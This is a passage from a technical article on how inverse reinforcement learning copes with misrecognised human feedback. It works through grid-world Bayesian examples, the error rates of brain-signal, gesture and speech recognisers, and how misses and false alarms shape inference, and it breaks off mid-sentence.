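# Robustness of inverse reinforcement learning to noisy or misrecognised human feedback

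## Inferring a task from feedback that must first be recognised

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do, or from how they react to what a machine does. These methods infer a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. If the inference went well, a machine that collects as much reward as it can will be doing the task the person had in mind. The standard formulation assumes error-free evidence. The formal definition in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) specifies that the learner has "perfectly observed" every recorded trajectory. Teaching by voice, gesture or brain activity breaks that assumption, because a recogniser, a classifier that turns the raw signal into a label such as "wrong", sometimes outputs a label the person did not mean.

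### Twenty-five possible goals

A small example from the 2014 simulations in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, by Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, illustrates most of the ideas. A device moves around a five-by-five grid. A person has one of the 25 cells in mind as the goal but does not say which. After every move the person judges it "right" or "wrong", and the device has to find the goal from these judgements. The original judgements were artificial signals and recorded brain activity, but spoken words are easier to picture.

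The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. Here the states are the 25 cells, and the actions are to step north, south, east or west, or to stay put. A transition rule gives the next state for each state and action. In general the next state is given only with some probability, but on this grid a step east always leads one cell east unless there is a wall. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The reward function r represents the task. If the goal is the north-west corner, r is 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. Any cell could be the goal, so there are 25 candidate reward functions, or task hypotheses.

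The action value Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, where a discount factor γ shrinks rewards for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, staying on the goal forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the device is in the centre and the goal is two cells east, a step east has a Q* of 8.1, staying put 7.29, and a step in any other direction 6.56.

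Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn a policy. For example, the Q-learning rule in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) updates the estimate of Q using the reward observed after each step. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward r is not given.

### Why several rewards fit the same data

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Rescaling a reward does not change which actions are best. The recorded behaviour may also be too limited to distinguish between two rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example of this third problem, in which a high reward at any one of three states would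 explain the same policy.

There is also a less obvious ambiguity. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, works through the proof that one can pick any bounded function Φ of the state and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, without changing the expert's choice probabilities at all. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any route: Φ of each new state comes in at one step and goes out at the step before, with the discount matching, until only Φ of the starting state remains. Every route gains the same amount, so no route becomes more attractive. More data cannot help with this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the leftover ambiguity for demonstrations and for comparisons between trajectories,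 and it survives in the limit of infinite data.

Researchers are still looking for good ways to choose among the remaining candidate rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return a flat reward, which cannot separate good behaviour from bad. It proposes choosing the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a known poor policy by the widest margin.

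The grid avoids most of this because all 25 candidates have the form "1 in one cell, 0 elsewhere", which leaves no room for constant, rescaled or Φ-shifted copies. The remaining problem is limited evidence. Neighbouring goals are the hard case because, as Grizou and colleagues point out, the policies for reaching them are almost identical. A move is correct if it shortens the path to the goal, or if the device stays put on the goal. With 25 cells and five actions, there are 125 possible moves. For two goals side by side at the eastern edge of the middle row, the correct label differs on only 12 of them, compared with 82 for goals in opposite corners. Only signals about moves whose labels differ, called discriminating signals, shift the odds between the two hypotheses.

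### Weighing the hypotheses

Since the data seldom leave a single reward standing, Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 to keep a probability for each. Bayes' rule gives

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) P(r).

The prior P(r) is the probability of reward r before any evidence. On the grid it can be 1/25 for each goal. The likelihood P(D | r) is the probability of the data D if r were the true reward. Multiplying the two for each r and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the posterior P(r | D).

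All the modelling of the person sits in the likelihood. For someone who demonstrates the task, the standard choice is the softmax model, here in the notation of the 2011 slides by Lopes, in *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

P(a | s, r) = exp(η Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q*(s, b)).

Better actions are more likely, but no action is impossible. The parameter η sets how reliably the person picks the best one. In the example with the goal two cells east, a demonstrator with η = 0 picks at random and goes east 20% of the time. With η = 1 the figure is 48%, and with η = 5 it is 98%. Ramachandran and Amir treat each observed choice as independent given the reward, so the likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of such terms, and they count it as an advantage that the expert need not be infallible. (They write α for this parameter. In what follows α means something else.)

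Kang derives this formula in two ways. Economists assume that a chooser maximises reward plus a private random shock drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Machine-learning researchers assume that the chooser gets a bonus for keeping the policy random. When the shock and the bonus are scaled to match, both assumptions give identical choice probabilities, so we can't tell from observed behaviour which is correct. This equivalence is mathematically convenient, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

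### Kinds of feedback

Bayes' rule applies to every kind of evidence a person gives, but each kind needs its own likelihood. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the data are the person's own states and actions. Evaluative feedback marks the machine's action as right or wrong, and *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) presents it as an alternative that spares the teacher from demonstrating. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) distinguishes evaluative feedback, which concerns the last action, from guidance, which names the next action to take, such as "west". A correction alters what the machine is doing, as when someone pushes a robot arm off its path and the learner treats the push as evidence about the reward. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends this approach to people rearranging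 the scene. In a preference comparison, the person picks the better of two behaviours, and the usual likelihood is a softmax over the behaviours' total rewards.

Grizou and colleagues use a very simple likelihood for "right" and "wrong" on the grid. The person calls a move right with probability 1 − α if it was optimal for a given goal, and with probability α otherwise. They set α, the teacher error rate, to 0.1.

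The softmax and this rule tolerate different mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compares two simulated teachers who judge pairs of robot behaviours. A softmax teacher errs mostly on close calls, while a teacher whose labels flip at random errs on easy and hard comparisons alike, and so produces some labels that no reward function can explain. Misheard words seem closer to random flips, at least when the sound of a word is unrelated to how bad the move was. A softmax demonstrator with η = 5 and a goal two cells east would step west less than once in 2,000 tries, but a recogniser that garbles one command in ten will often report mistakes that large. Lowering η enough would make such records plausible, but the model would then treat the entire demonstration as careless.

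### The other "IRL"

Some authors use IRL to mean interactive rather than inverse reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) defines interactive reinforcement learning as learning that uses human feedback, with or without a reward from the environment. The aim is often to speed up learning, and the method need not infer a reward function. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), agents eventually learned the task from a sparse environmental reward alone, but learned it sooner when they also received feedback decoded from the brain activity of twelve participants.

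This matters for robustness because, when the environment supplies its own reward, a misread signal may slow learning, but later rewards can still correct the learner's errors. The grid device receives no such reward, so everything it can learn about the goal comes through the recogniser. Its learning is interactive because feedback arrives move by move, and inverse because it produces a reward function.

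### Four ways to get a wrong record

Suppose the goal is to the west, the device steps east, and the record for that step shows "right". This could have happened in four ways.

The person may have misjudged the move because they lost track or did not see the step properly. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) list inconsistency and mistakes among the persistent difficulties of learning from a human teacher. Some methods allow for such errors. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes Advise, a 2013 method that assumes feedback is correct only with some fixed probability and for that reason outperformed its rivals on synthetic feedback.

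A person may correctly judge a move and say "wrong", but the recogniser may misread the feedback. This is misrecognition, and its frequency is the recognition error rate, ε. The rate can be large; Grizou and colleagues cite accuracies of around 80% for error-related potentials, which are brain responses to a perceived error, recorded by scalp electrodes. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, a companion study by the same group with four live users, models misrecognition separately from human error, using one term for the chance that the user assesses a move wrongly and another for the classifier's reading of the brain signal.

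A correctly recognised label can also be assigned to the wrong move. In the grid experiments, the brain signal came from a window 200 to 700 milliseconds after each action. If a device moved again after 300 milliseconds, the responses to both moves would overlap in that window. Speech has the same problem over longer intervals, since a slow "right" about the previous step can come after the current one.

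Finally, the learner may misinterpret a word even when it is recognised correctly and credited to the correct move. In English, for example, "right" can be praise or a direction. Lopes observes that people don't follow teaching protocols rigidly. They add extra words and gestures, and they lean towards positive feedback, partly to motivate the learner. A "right" meant to motivate says something like "keep trying", and better speech recognition won't prevent the learner from treating it as a judgement of the last move.

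These faults need different repairs, even though a single bad entry looks the same in each case. Asking the person to repeat the word can fix a misreading. It does little for a misjudgement and nothing for a misunderstanding, because the person gives the same word and the system misinterprets it in the same way.

### One misheard word

The grid's columns are numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. The true goal is the north-west corner, in column 1. The device starts in the centre and gives every possible goal a probability of 4%. It steps east, and the person says "wrong", but the recogniser outputs "right".

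A step east is correct for ten of the 25 goals, those in columns 4 and 5. With α = 0.1, each of these ten gets a weight of 0.9 and each of the other fifteen gets 0.1. After rescaling, the probability of the true goal falls from 4% to just under 1%, whereas a correct reading would have raised it to 6.2%. Suppose the recogniser makes no further mistakes, and the device takes another step east, which is a sensible way to tell column 4 from column 5, and then comes back.

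| Move along the middle row | Person says | Record shows | Each cell in columns 1–3 (includes the goal) | Each cell in column 4 | Each cell in column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| East, column 3 to 4 | wrong | right | 1.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| East, 4 to 5 | wrong | wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| West, 5 to 4 | right | right | 1.7% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| West, 4 to 3 | right | right | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

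The second and third signals are accurate but barely help identify the true goal, because a goal in column 4 predicts the same two labels. The fourth signal does distinguish them, but it only makes them equally probable because the first was misread. If the recogniser had classified the first word correctly, the true goal would now be 81 times as probable as any cell in column 4. Making up for a misread discriminating signal therefore takes two correct ones, one to cancel it and one to supply the evidence it should have given.

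The recogniser's errors do so little harm here only because α is above zero. The value was meant to allow for human error, but it also allows for the recogniser's. With α = 0, the first misreading would set the true goal's probability to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. The second signal would then eliminate column 5 and the fourth would eliminate column 4. All 25 goals would then have probability zero, and Bayes' rule could no longer normalise the probabilities.

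## How often feedback is misrecognised, and in what pattern

On the grid, it took two correct signals to make up for one misheard word. How often such errors occur depends on the channel the feedback comes through. This section starts with error-related potentials (ErrPs), which have the most published measurements.

### Brain signals

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 articles, all on laboratory experiments, with average detection accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. The 54% comes from two people who watched a robot choose targets for drilling. Decoders reached about 60% when people watched an arm move along a line towards a target, 78.6% when a simulated wheelchair approached obstacles, and around 81.8% in a guessing game with a humanoid robot. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned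 Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports figures mostly between 70% and 90% for twelve people, using replayed recordings.

Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, had already cited an accuracy of about 80% for a 2008 experiment in which five people steered a cursor. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but decoders still make many mistakes.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how often the robot was wrong. In most of the reviewed experiments, the researchers programmed it to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials, so a recogniser that always output "right" would have scored 65% to 80%. If the 54% and 60% are plain accuracies, both are below that range. If they instead average the accuracies for right and wrong actions, both are slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

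### Misses and false alarms

A confusion matrix avoids this problem by counting each kind of mistake separately. The 87.2% at the top of the review's range comes from Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, who had eight people teach a robot arm to respond to gestures. When the robot started with a little prior knowledge, 100 of its actions broke down like this on average:

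| | Decoder output "right" | Decoder output "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's action was right | 78.5 | 8.9 (false alarms) |
| Robot's action was wrong | 4.0 (misses) | 8.7 (hits) |

The decoder was correct on 87.2 actions (78.5 + 8.7). The robot acted correctly 87.4 times, so a decoder that always output "right" would have been slightly more accurate but would have taught the robot nothing. About half of the "wrong" labels were given to correct actions.

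Balanced accuracy is less misleading because it averages the share of wrong actions that the decoder catches (the hit rate) and the share of right actions that it labels "right". A decoder that labels every action "right" scores 0% and 100%, which average to 50%. The decoder in the table scores about 69% and 90%, for a balanced accuracy of about 79%.

This matrix compares the decoder's output with what the robot did, because nobody can check directly what the person thought of the action. A participant's lapse of attention therefore counts as a decoding error. Kim and colleagues asked participants how often they had missed an action and concluded that this was rare, but in principle the measured rate mixes the recognition error rate ε with the teacher error rate α. Anyone who uses the measured rate as ε and adds a separate allowance for human error may count some mistakes twice.

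### When wrong actions become rare

Suppose a robot gets 20 of every 100 actions wrong, and a recogniser labels 80% of the right actions and 80% of the wrong ones correctly. It labels 16 of the 20 wrong actions as wrong, but also 16 of the 80 right ones, so half of its "wrong" labels are false.

Now the robot improves and gets only 5 actions in 100 wrong. The recogniser flags 4 of them, along with 19 of the 95 right actions. That makes 19 false flags out of 23, or about 83%. The accuracy is 80% in both cases. In general, if b is the share of actions that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

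share of "wrong" labels that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb].

Catching more of the wrong actions barely helps, since 19 of 24 flags would be false even with a perfect hit rate. For only half the flags to be false again at the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4%. Meanwhile, the share of "right" labels that are false drops from 6% to about 1%.

As a robot learns and makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the "wrong" signals it receives are false. If it changes its behaviour after every "wrong" signal, it will increasingly unlearn things it had right. Laboratory experiments can hide this because their programmed mistakes occur at a fixed rate. For example, *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) recorded each person's responses to 500 robot movements, 100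 of them wrong. A robot that had mostly learned its task would make a much smaller share of wrong movements.

A Bayesian learner like the one on the grid copes better because it allows for recognition errors. With the 80% recogniser, a "wrong" label shifts the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 towards goals for which the move was a mistake, however rare mistakes are. For the decoder in the table above, the same calculation gives a factor of nearly 7 for a "wrong" label and only about 3 for a "right" label, even though half of the "wrong" labels were false. This is because the decoder seldom output "wrong" after a right action but output "right" after nearly a third of the wrong ones. To calculate these factors, the learner needs the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't determine them.

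### A live test at 90%

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, tested ErrP feedback live. Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one, with two people doing both. Each person gestured left, right or forward and watched what the arm did, and their brain response was the only feedback. The researchers had already trained each person's decoder on recordings made while that person only watched the robot.

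The decoder's balanced accuracy averaged 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one, where it ranged from 73% to 98%. With the real arm, the decoder detected every wrong action for five of the seven people, but only 50% and 57% of them for the other two.

The perfect scores rest on very little data. The real arm made only four to seven wrong actions per person, and four of the five people with perfect scores saw only four. A decoder with a true hit rate of 80% would catch all four about 41% of the time. Across all seven people, the decoder caught 28 of the 34 wrong actions. The published rates imply about 27 false alarms, so roughly half of the "wrong" labels were false. With the simulated arm, false alarms outnumbered hits, 76 to 63.

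The arms still learned, largely because of the design. The decoder examined two overlapping stretches of brain signal after each action and output "right" only if neither looked like an error, which makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. The learner received a reward of 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so a wrong action earned the full reward after a miss, while a false alarm only withheld a reward. One participant's decoder raised false alarms on 27% of right actions with the simulated arm, yet the arm made only 6 mistakes in 90. With the real arm, the people whose decoders missed the most errors also saw the arm make the most mistakes.

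The designer therefore has some control over which mistake does more damage. If a "wrong" made the robot stop or go back, the same decoder would be much more annoying to use.

### Gestures, speech and faces

Other channels have fewer measurements, and researchers report them in different ways. Kim and colleagues (2020) used an infrared hand tracker to read gestures. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) tested a robot arm that detected its own mistakes from users' words and facial movements. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) used behaviour recorded on video.

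| Channel | Task | People | Live? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracking (Kim and colleagues, 2020) | Teach an arm by gesture | 8 | Yes | About 94% of gestures read correctly |
| Muscle signals (in Achanccaray and colleagues) | Correct a robot's choice of target | 3 | Yes | 65.8% accuracy for left-hand gestures, 85.2% for right |
| Spoken reports (Stiber and colleagues) | Assemble a bench; pack boxes | 14 | Yes | 100% of robot errors caught; 91.7% |
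| Spoken reports plus facial and spoken reactions (Stiber and colleagues) | Same two tasks | 14 | Yes | 100% of robot errors caught in both |
| Reactions on video (*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*) | Detect a robot error | 26 | No | 93.5% accuracy, with a model for each person |

Hand tracking seems the most reliable of these, but its errors were uneven. Kim and colleagues list all nine misread gestures from one person's session of 120 trials. The tracker read "left" as "right" four times, "upward" as "forward" four times and "right" as "left" once. When a gesture is used as guidance, reading "left" as "right" is about the worst possible mistake. Some errors occurred because people's hands drifted out of the camera's range, or because they began closing a hand they had earlier kept open, without noticing the change. In the muscle-signal data, left-hand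 gestures were misread more than twice as often as right-hand ones. A single ε for the whole channel would be misleading when errors are this uneven.

The speech figures give the share of robot errors that the system caught, out of those that participants said they had noticed. They depend on more than word recognition, because a person who noticed an error and kept quiet would lower the figure even if the software transcribed every word correctly. One participant said they hadn't planned to report a mistake because they weren't sure the robot could fix it. The sample also slightly favours the software, since Stiber and colleagues excluded two of their 30 recruits, citing a failed check and speech that the system could not transcribe reasonably. The percentages don't account for false alarms.

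Speech was also slow. With spoken reports alone, the system detected an error 11.2 seconds after it happened in the assembly task and 6.7 seconds after in the packing task. Delays this long make it easy to attribute a report to the wrong action.

Adding reactions cut these delays to 9.0 and 4.8 seconds. Facial movements, or remarks that fell short of a report, were the first sign of 38.5% of the errors in assembly and 53.8% in packing. The robot responded to these signs by pausing and asking something like "Is everything going according to plan?", so a false alarm led to an unneeded question but did not add a false label to the record. The perfect detection score is for this whole process, including the question, so it provides little evidence of how accurately software can read a face.

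The 93.5% for recorded reactions depends on the model having learned from the same person. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, also found that their detector generalised especially well within one person's data. They used a neck-worn camera to film people from below the chin as they watched videos of robots and humans failing, and analysed recordings of 25 people. For the failure videos, they labelled all footage of the viewer after the moment of failure as a reaction. A viewer who kept a straight face would therefore still be labelled as reacting, which would produce errors that no recogniser could avoid.

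It is less clear how well such detectors work on new people and tasks. Stiber and colleagues trained their facial model on other people's reactions during assembly, and it still flagged errors in the packing task. This is consistent with an earlier comparison, described in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), which suggested that facial and other non-verbal signs of emotion generalise across situations better than words do. A recogniser for spoken feedback may therefore need more adjustment for each new task than one for facial expressions.

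### Two unreliable channels at once

Kim and colleagues' 2020 experiment is especially useful because the robot depended on two recognisers, and the researchers recorded the errors of both. A person made a gesture, the hand tracker turned it into numbers, the arm chose a movement, and the ErrP decoder read the person's response. The learner received a reward of 1 for "right" and −0.25 for "wrong". After about 30 trials, a tone signalled the person to add a fourth gesture. Most sessions lasted 90 trials. The researchers filmed the gestures to compare them later with the tracker's data.

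The learner was a contextual bandit, which picks one action per situation and receives the reward immediately. It predicts each action's reward from the gesture, adds a bonus for actions whose reward estimates are still uncertain, and takes the action with the highest total. Because it treats the decoded signal as the reward itself, it is not inverse reinforcement learning. Its actions also have no later consequences, unlike a step on the grid. The error rates apply to inverse reinforcement learning better than the learning curves do.

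Each person taught the robot under two conditions, one where it started from nothing and one where it had already seen a few example pairs of gesture and action with perfect feedback.

| Per 100 actions | With prior knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Misread gestures | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Decoder misses | 4.0 | 15.3 |
| Decoder false alarms | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Wrong robot actions | 12.6 | 31.8 |

For the robots with prior knowledge, learning had stabilised before the fourth gesture appeared. It had not yet stabilised for the robots without prior knowledge, whose mistakes fell sharply in the middle third of the session despite the new gesture. The robots with prior knowledge made slightly more mistakes during that period, though the increase was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that these robots were already so confident in three actions that they were slow to try the fourth.

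Learning failed for one person, in the condition without prior knowledge. The decoder hardly ever detected that person's ErrPs, so the robot kept receiving full rewards for wrong actions. Other sessions show signs of a milder version of this problem. Without prior knowledge, the decoder missed 37% of wrong actions in the average session, but about 48% when sessions are weighted by their number of wrong actions. Miss rates were evidently higher in sessions with more wrong actions, as would be expected if misses teach the robot to repeat wrong actions, giving the decoder more errors to miss.

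Kim and colleagues conclude that misses are more harmful than false alarms, citing a correlation of 0.93 between misses and wrong actions in sessions without prior knowledge. Part of that correlation is automatic, since every miss is itself a wrong action. The share of wrong actions that the decoder missed is a fairer measure, and its correlation with wrong actions was 0.71 without prior knowledge and only 0.21 with it. The corresponding correlations for the false-alarm rate were 0.49 and 0.58. Misses therefore look more harmful when the robot has no prior knowledge, but false alarms seem to have mattered at least as much when it had some.

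The order of the sessions weakens the comparison between the two conditions. All participants did the sessions with prior knowledge first, to spare them the frustration of starting with a robot that had none, so tiredness could explain some of the poorer decoding in later sessions.

The two kinds of error also interacted. Suppose a person gestures left, but the tracker records "right" and the arm moves right. The person sees a mistake, and the decoder correctly outputs "wrong". But the learner has a record of a "right" gesture followed by a move to the right, so it learns that this correct pairing is bad. If the decoder instead misses the person's response, the two errors cancel and the learner learns that the pairing is good.

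Of the nine misread gestures in the session described earlier, six produced a false lesson in this way. In two others, a miss by the brain decoder cancelled out the misreading. In the ninth, the arm's movement matched neither the real gesture nor the recorded one, so "wrong" was the correct lesson either way. With a perfect brain decoder, the robot would have learned eight false lessons instead of six.

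## Putting the recognition error rate into the inference

A learner that assumes perfect recognition can discard every task hypothesis that a label contradicts, but each misread signal contradicts the true task. If the recogniser misreads 20% of signals, the probability that the learner has not discarded the true task after ten signals is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At a 10% error rate, it is about 35%.

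Asking fewer, better questions doesn't solve this. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a learner that always picks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly, then drops those that disagree with the answer. With 25 possible goals, five yes-or-no questions could be enough, since 2^5 is 32. But at a 20% error rate, all five answers are correct only 33% of the time. If any answer is wrong, the learner drops the true goal and ends up with a wrong one as its only candidate.

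An obvious fix is to ask each question five times and take the majority answer. Each majority is then correct 94% of the time, and all five majorities are correct 74% of the time, but this takes 25 signals in total. Nowak uses this kind of repetition as a benchmark and finds that, at least according to the best available bounds, the number of signals it needs grows faster with the number of hypotheses than for a learner that never discards any of them.

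### Counting matches and mismatches

Suppose the person judges every move correctly, and the recogniser flips each label with probability ε, regardless of the move and of any earlier errors. If g is the true goal, a recorded label agrees with the one g predicts with probability 1 − ε and disagrees with probability ε. Since the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(D | g) = (1 − ε)^matches × ε^mismatches.

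This is the noisy likelihood, and it goes into Bayes' rule like any other likelihood. If ε = 0.2 and two of ten signals are misread, the true goal matches eight labels and has a likelihood of 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067. The two errors don't reduce it to zero, and it is still higher than the likelihood of a rival goal that matches only six labels, which is about 0.0004.

Only the ratio of the two matters. Dividing one likelihood by the other gives

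odds of g against h = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(matches of g − matches of h),

assuming both goals were equally probable at the start. Here that is 4^2, or 16 to 1. Non-discriminating signals add equally to both counts and cancel out.

### Adding the person's own mistakes

If the person sometimes misjudges a move, the record can be wrong in two ways. The person may misjudge the move and the recogniser read the answer correctly, or the person may judge it correctly and the recogniser misread the answer. If both go wrong, the mistakes cancel and the record is right. The share of wrong labels is therefore

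α(1 − ε) + (1 − α)ε.

With a teacher error rate of 10% and a recognition error rate of 20%, the combined error rate is 8% + 18% = 26%. Adding the two rates would give 30%, because it would count the 2% of double mistakes twice when they should not count at all. The formula assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. A hesitant "right" from an unsure teacher might well be harder to recognise, in which case the true figure would differ.

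The combined rate then replaces ε in the likelihood. If a recogniser's measured error rate already includes the person's lapses, as it does for most brain-signal decoders, that rate can replace ε directly.

### What one signal is worth

It is easier to add up evidence than to multiply odds, so take logarithms. A correctly read discriminating signal adds ln((1 − ε)/ε) to the log-odds in favour of the true task, and a misread one subtracts the same amount. The first happens with probability 1 − ε and the second with probability ε, so the average gain is

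(1 − 2ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε).

At 20% error, each signal adds an average of 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83 to the log-odds. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to log-odds of 4.60, so reaching them takes 4.60/0.83, or about six signals, on average.

| Error rate | Factor by which one label changes the odds | Average evidence per discriminating signal | Signals for odds of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.76 | 3 |
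| 20% | 4 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.34 | 14 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 57 |

The combined error rate of 26% from the example above requires about nine signals. A teacher who misjudges one move in ten therefore adds about three signals to the number needed for the recogniser's 20% error alone.

The number of signals needed rises steeply with the error rate because a noisier signal is correct less often and also counts for less when it is correct. Close to 50% error, halving the margin over guessing roughly quadruples the number needed. Raising a recogniser's accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts the number by about 43 for each pair of tasks, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% cuts it by only three.

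These figures are averages, and individual runs vary. After six discriminating signals with a 20% error rate, the odds have reached 99 to 1 in about 66% of runs, those with at most one misreading.

The table also leaves out every signal that doesn't discriminate. The labels for the two neighbouring goals at the eastern edge of the grid differ on only 12 of the 125 moves, so a device that picked moves at random would need about 60 moves to collect six discriminating signals. For goals in opposite corners, it would need about nine.

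Nowak proves that, under certain conditions, the number of signals needed for a given confidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. By this formula, going from 25 cells to 400 raises the number needed for 99% confidence by about a third. The conditions are demanding. The learner must be free to ask any question at any time, and there must nearly always be a question that divides the remaining probability fairly evenly. A robot that has to travel to a cell before asking about it doesn't meet the first condition.

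### Assuming the wrong error rate

Designers seldom know ε exactly, but a wrong value is less harmful than it might seem. With n signals, the likelihood can be rewritten as

P(D | g) = (1 − ε)^n × (ε/(1 − ε))^mismatches.

The first factor is the same for every task. The second shrinks with each mismatch, as long as ε is between zero and 50%. The tasks therefore rank from fewest mismatches to most, whatever value of ε the designer picks in that range.

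The assumed error rate does change the learner's confidence. Suppose one task leads another by four matches. The odds in its favour are 6,561 to 1 if the assumed error rate is 10%, 256 to 1 at 20%, 30 to 1 at 30% and 5 to 1 at 40%. A designer who assumes 10% when the truth is 40% gets the same favourite but puts the odds at 6,561 to 1 when they should be 5 to 1. This matters most when the learner uses its confidence to decide when to stop asking for feedback.

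The misheard word in the 25-goal example shows the same pattern. The true goal and each cell in column 4 matched three of the four labels, so they would have tied at any assumed error rate. Assuming a rate of 26% instead of the original 10% would only have raised the probability of each cell in column 5 from 0.1% to 0.6%.

This result depends on three assumptions. First, the error rate must be below 50%. Above that, most labels are wrong, and a learner that assumes a rate below 50% will prefer the worst hypotheses. Second, the tasks must start out equally probable. If a rival task was ten times as probable before any feedback, a lead of four matches is enough to overcome its advantage at an assumed error rate of 30%, but not at 40%. Third, each task must predict a definite label for each move. If the person finds some moves hard to judge, a mismatch on a close call should count for less than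 one on an obvious blunder, and the ranking can then depend on ε.

The result also assumes a fixed record. A learner that uses its current probabilities to choose its next move will make different moves under different assumed error rates, and so end up with a different record.

Nowak allows for this and finds that assuming too much noise is safer than assuming too little. The proof covers a learner that chooses its questions as it goes, and it guarantees convergence only if the assumed error rate is below 50% and higher than the true rate for the noisiest question. When the true rate is 20%, the guaranteed speed of convergence is highest at an assumed rate of about 33% and falls to zero at 20%. The zero comes from the method of proof, since a learner that assumes exactly the right rate still gains evidence on average, as the table shows. But a learner that assumes too little noise can give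 a few early misreadings so much weight that it takes a long time to recover.

### When misses and false alarms differ

When a recogniser's miss and false-alarm rates differ, as they often do for brain signals, the noise model can change the ranking itself.

Suppose five moves are all wrong if the goal is A and all right if it is B. The record shows "right" three times and "wrong" twice, so it matches B on three moves and A on two. B therefore ranks above A as long as the same error rate, below 50%, applies to every move.

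Now suppose the labels came from the decoder in Kim and colleagues' 2020 sessions with prior knowledge, which correctly labelled about 69% of wrong actions and 90% of right ones. If the goal is A, the decoder missed three of five wrong actions, which has a probability of 0.69^2 × 0.31^3, or 1.4%. If the goal is B, it mislabelled two of five right actions as wrong, which has a probability of 0.10^2 × 0.90^3, or 0.7%. A is now twice as probable as B, because this decoder misses wrong actions much more often than it mislabels right ones.

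With a worse decoder, more data can make a learner that counts matches more certain of the wrong goal. For example, a decoder might miss 60% of wrong actions and raise false alarms on 10% of right ones. If the goal is A and the device keeps making moves like the five above, 60% of the labels will be "right", and the learner will grow more certain of B. A learner that uses separate rates for misses and false alarms multiplies the odds for A by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after each "wrong" label, but divides them by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 after each "right" one. After ten signals, four of them "wrong", the odds for A are about 22 to 1.

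A better mix of moves would also help. If half the moves were right under A and wrong under B, A would match 65% of the labels on average, and simply counting matches would identify it. A high miss rate is therefore most dangerous when the device mainly tests moves that are wrong under the true task.

The general remedy is to use the whole confusion matrix. For each hypothesis, the learner works out which label the person should have intended, looks up the probability that the recogniser would turn it into the recorded label, and multiplies these probabilities over all signals. This works for any number of labels, including guidance such as "left" and "right", where a recogniser may mistake one for the other more often than the reverse.

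### Finding a goal from brain responses

*Shared-control brain-computer interface for a two dimensional reaching task* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2013) tested this kind of inference live. Four people watched a cursor move around a five-by-five grid, and the system had to infer the goal from their error-related potentials alone. The cursor's fifth action was to draw blue circles, rather than stay still, to signal that it had reached the goal.

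Each person first spent 30 minutes watching the cursor make programmed moves, which gave about 400 labelled responses for training a decoder. Before the live runs, the researchers also computed the action values Q* for all 25 possible goals and turned them into shares, q_g(s, a), using the softmax formula given earlier for demonstrators, with η = 1/0.3. The better an action is for goal g compared with the alternatives, the closer its share is to one. After each move, the decoder gave a probability c that the person had judged it right, and the learner multiplied the probability of every goal by

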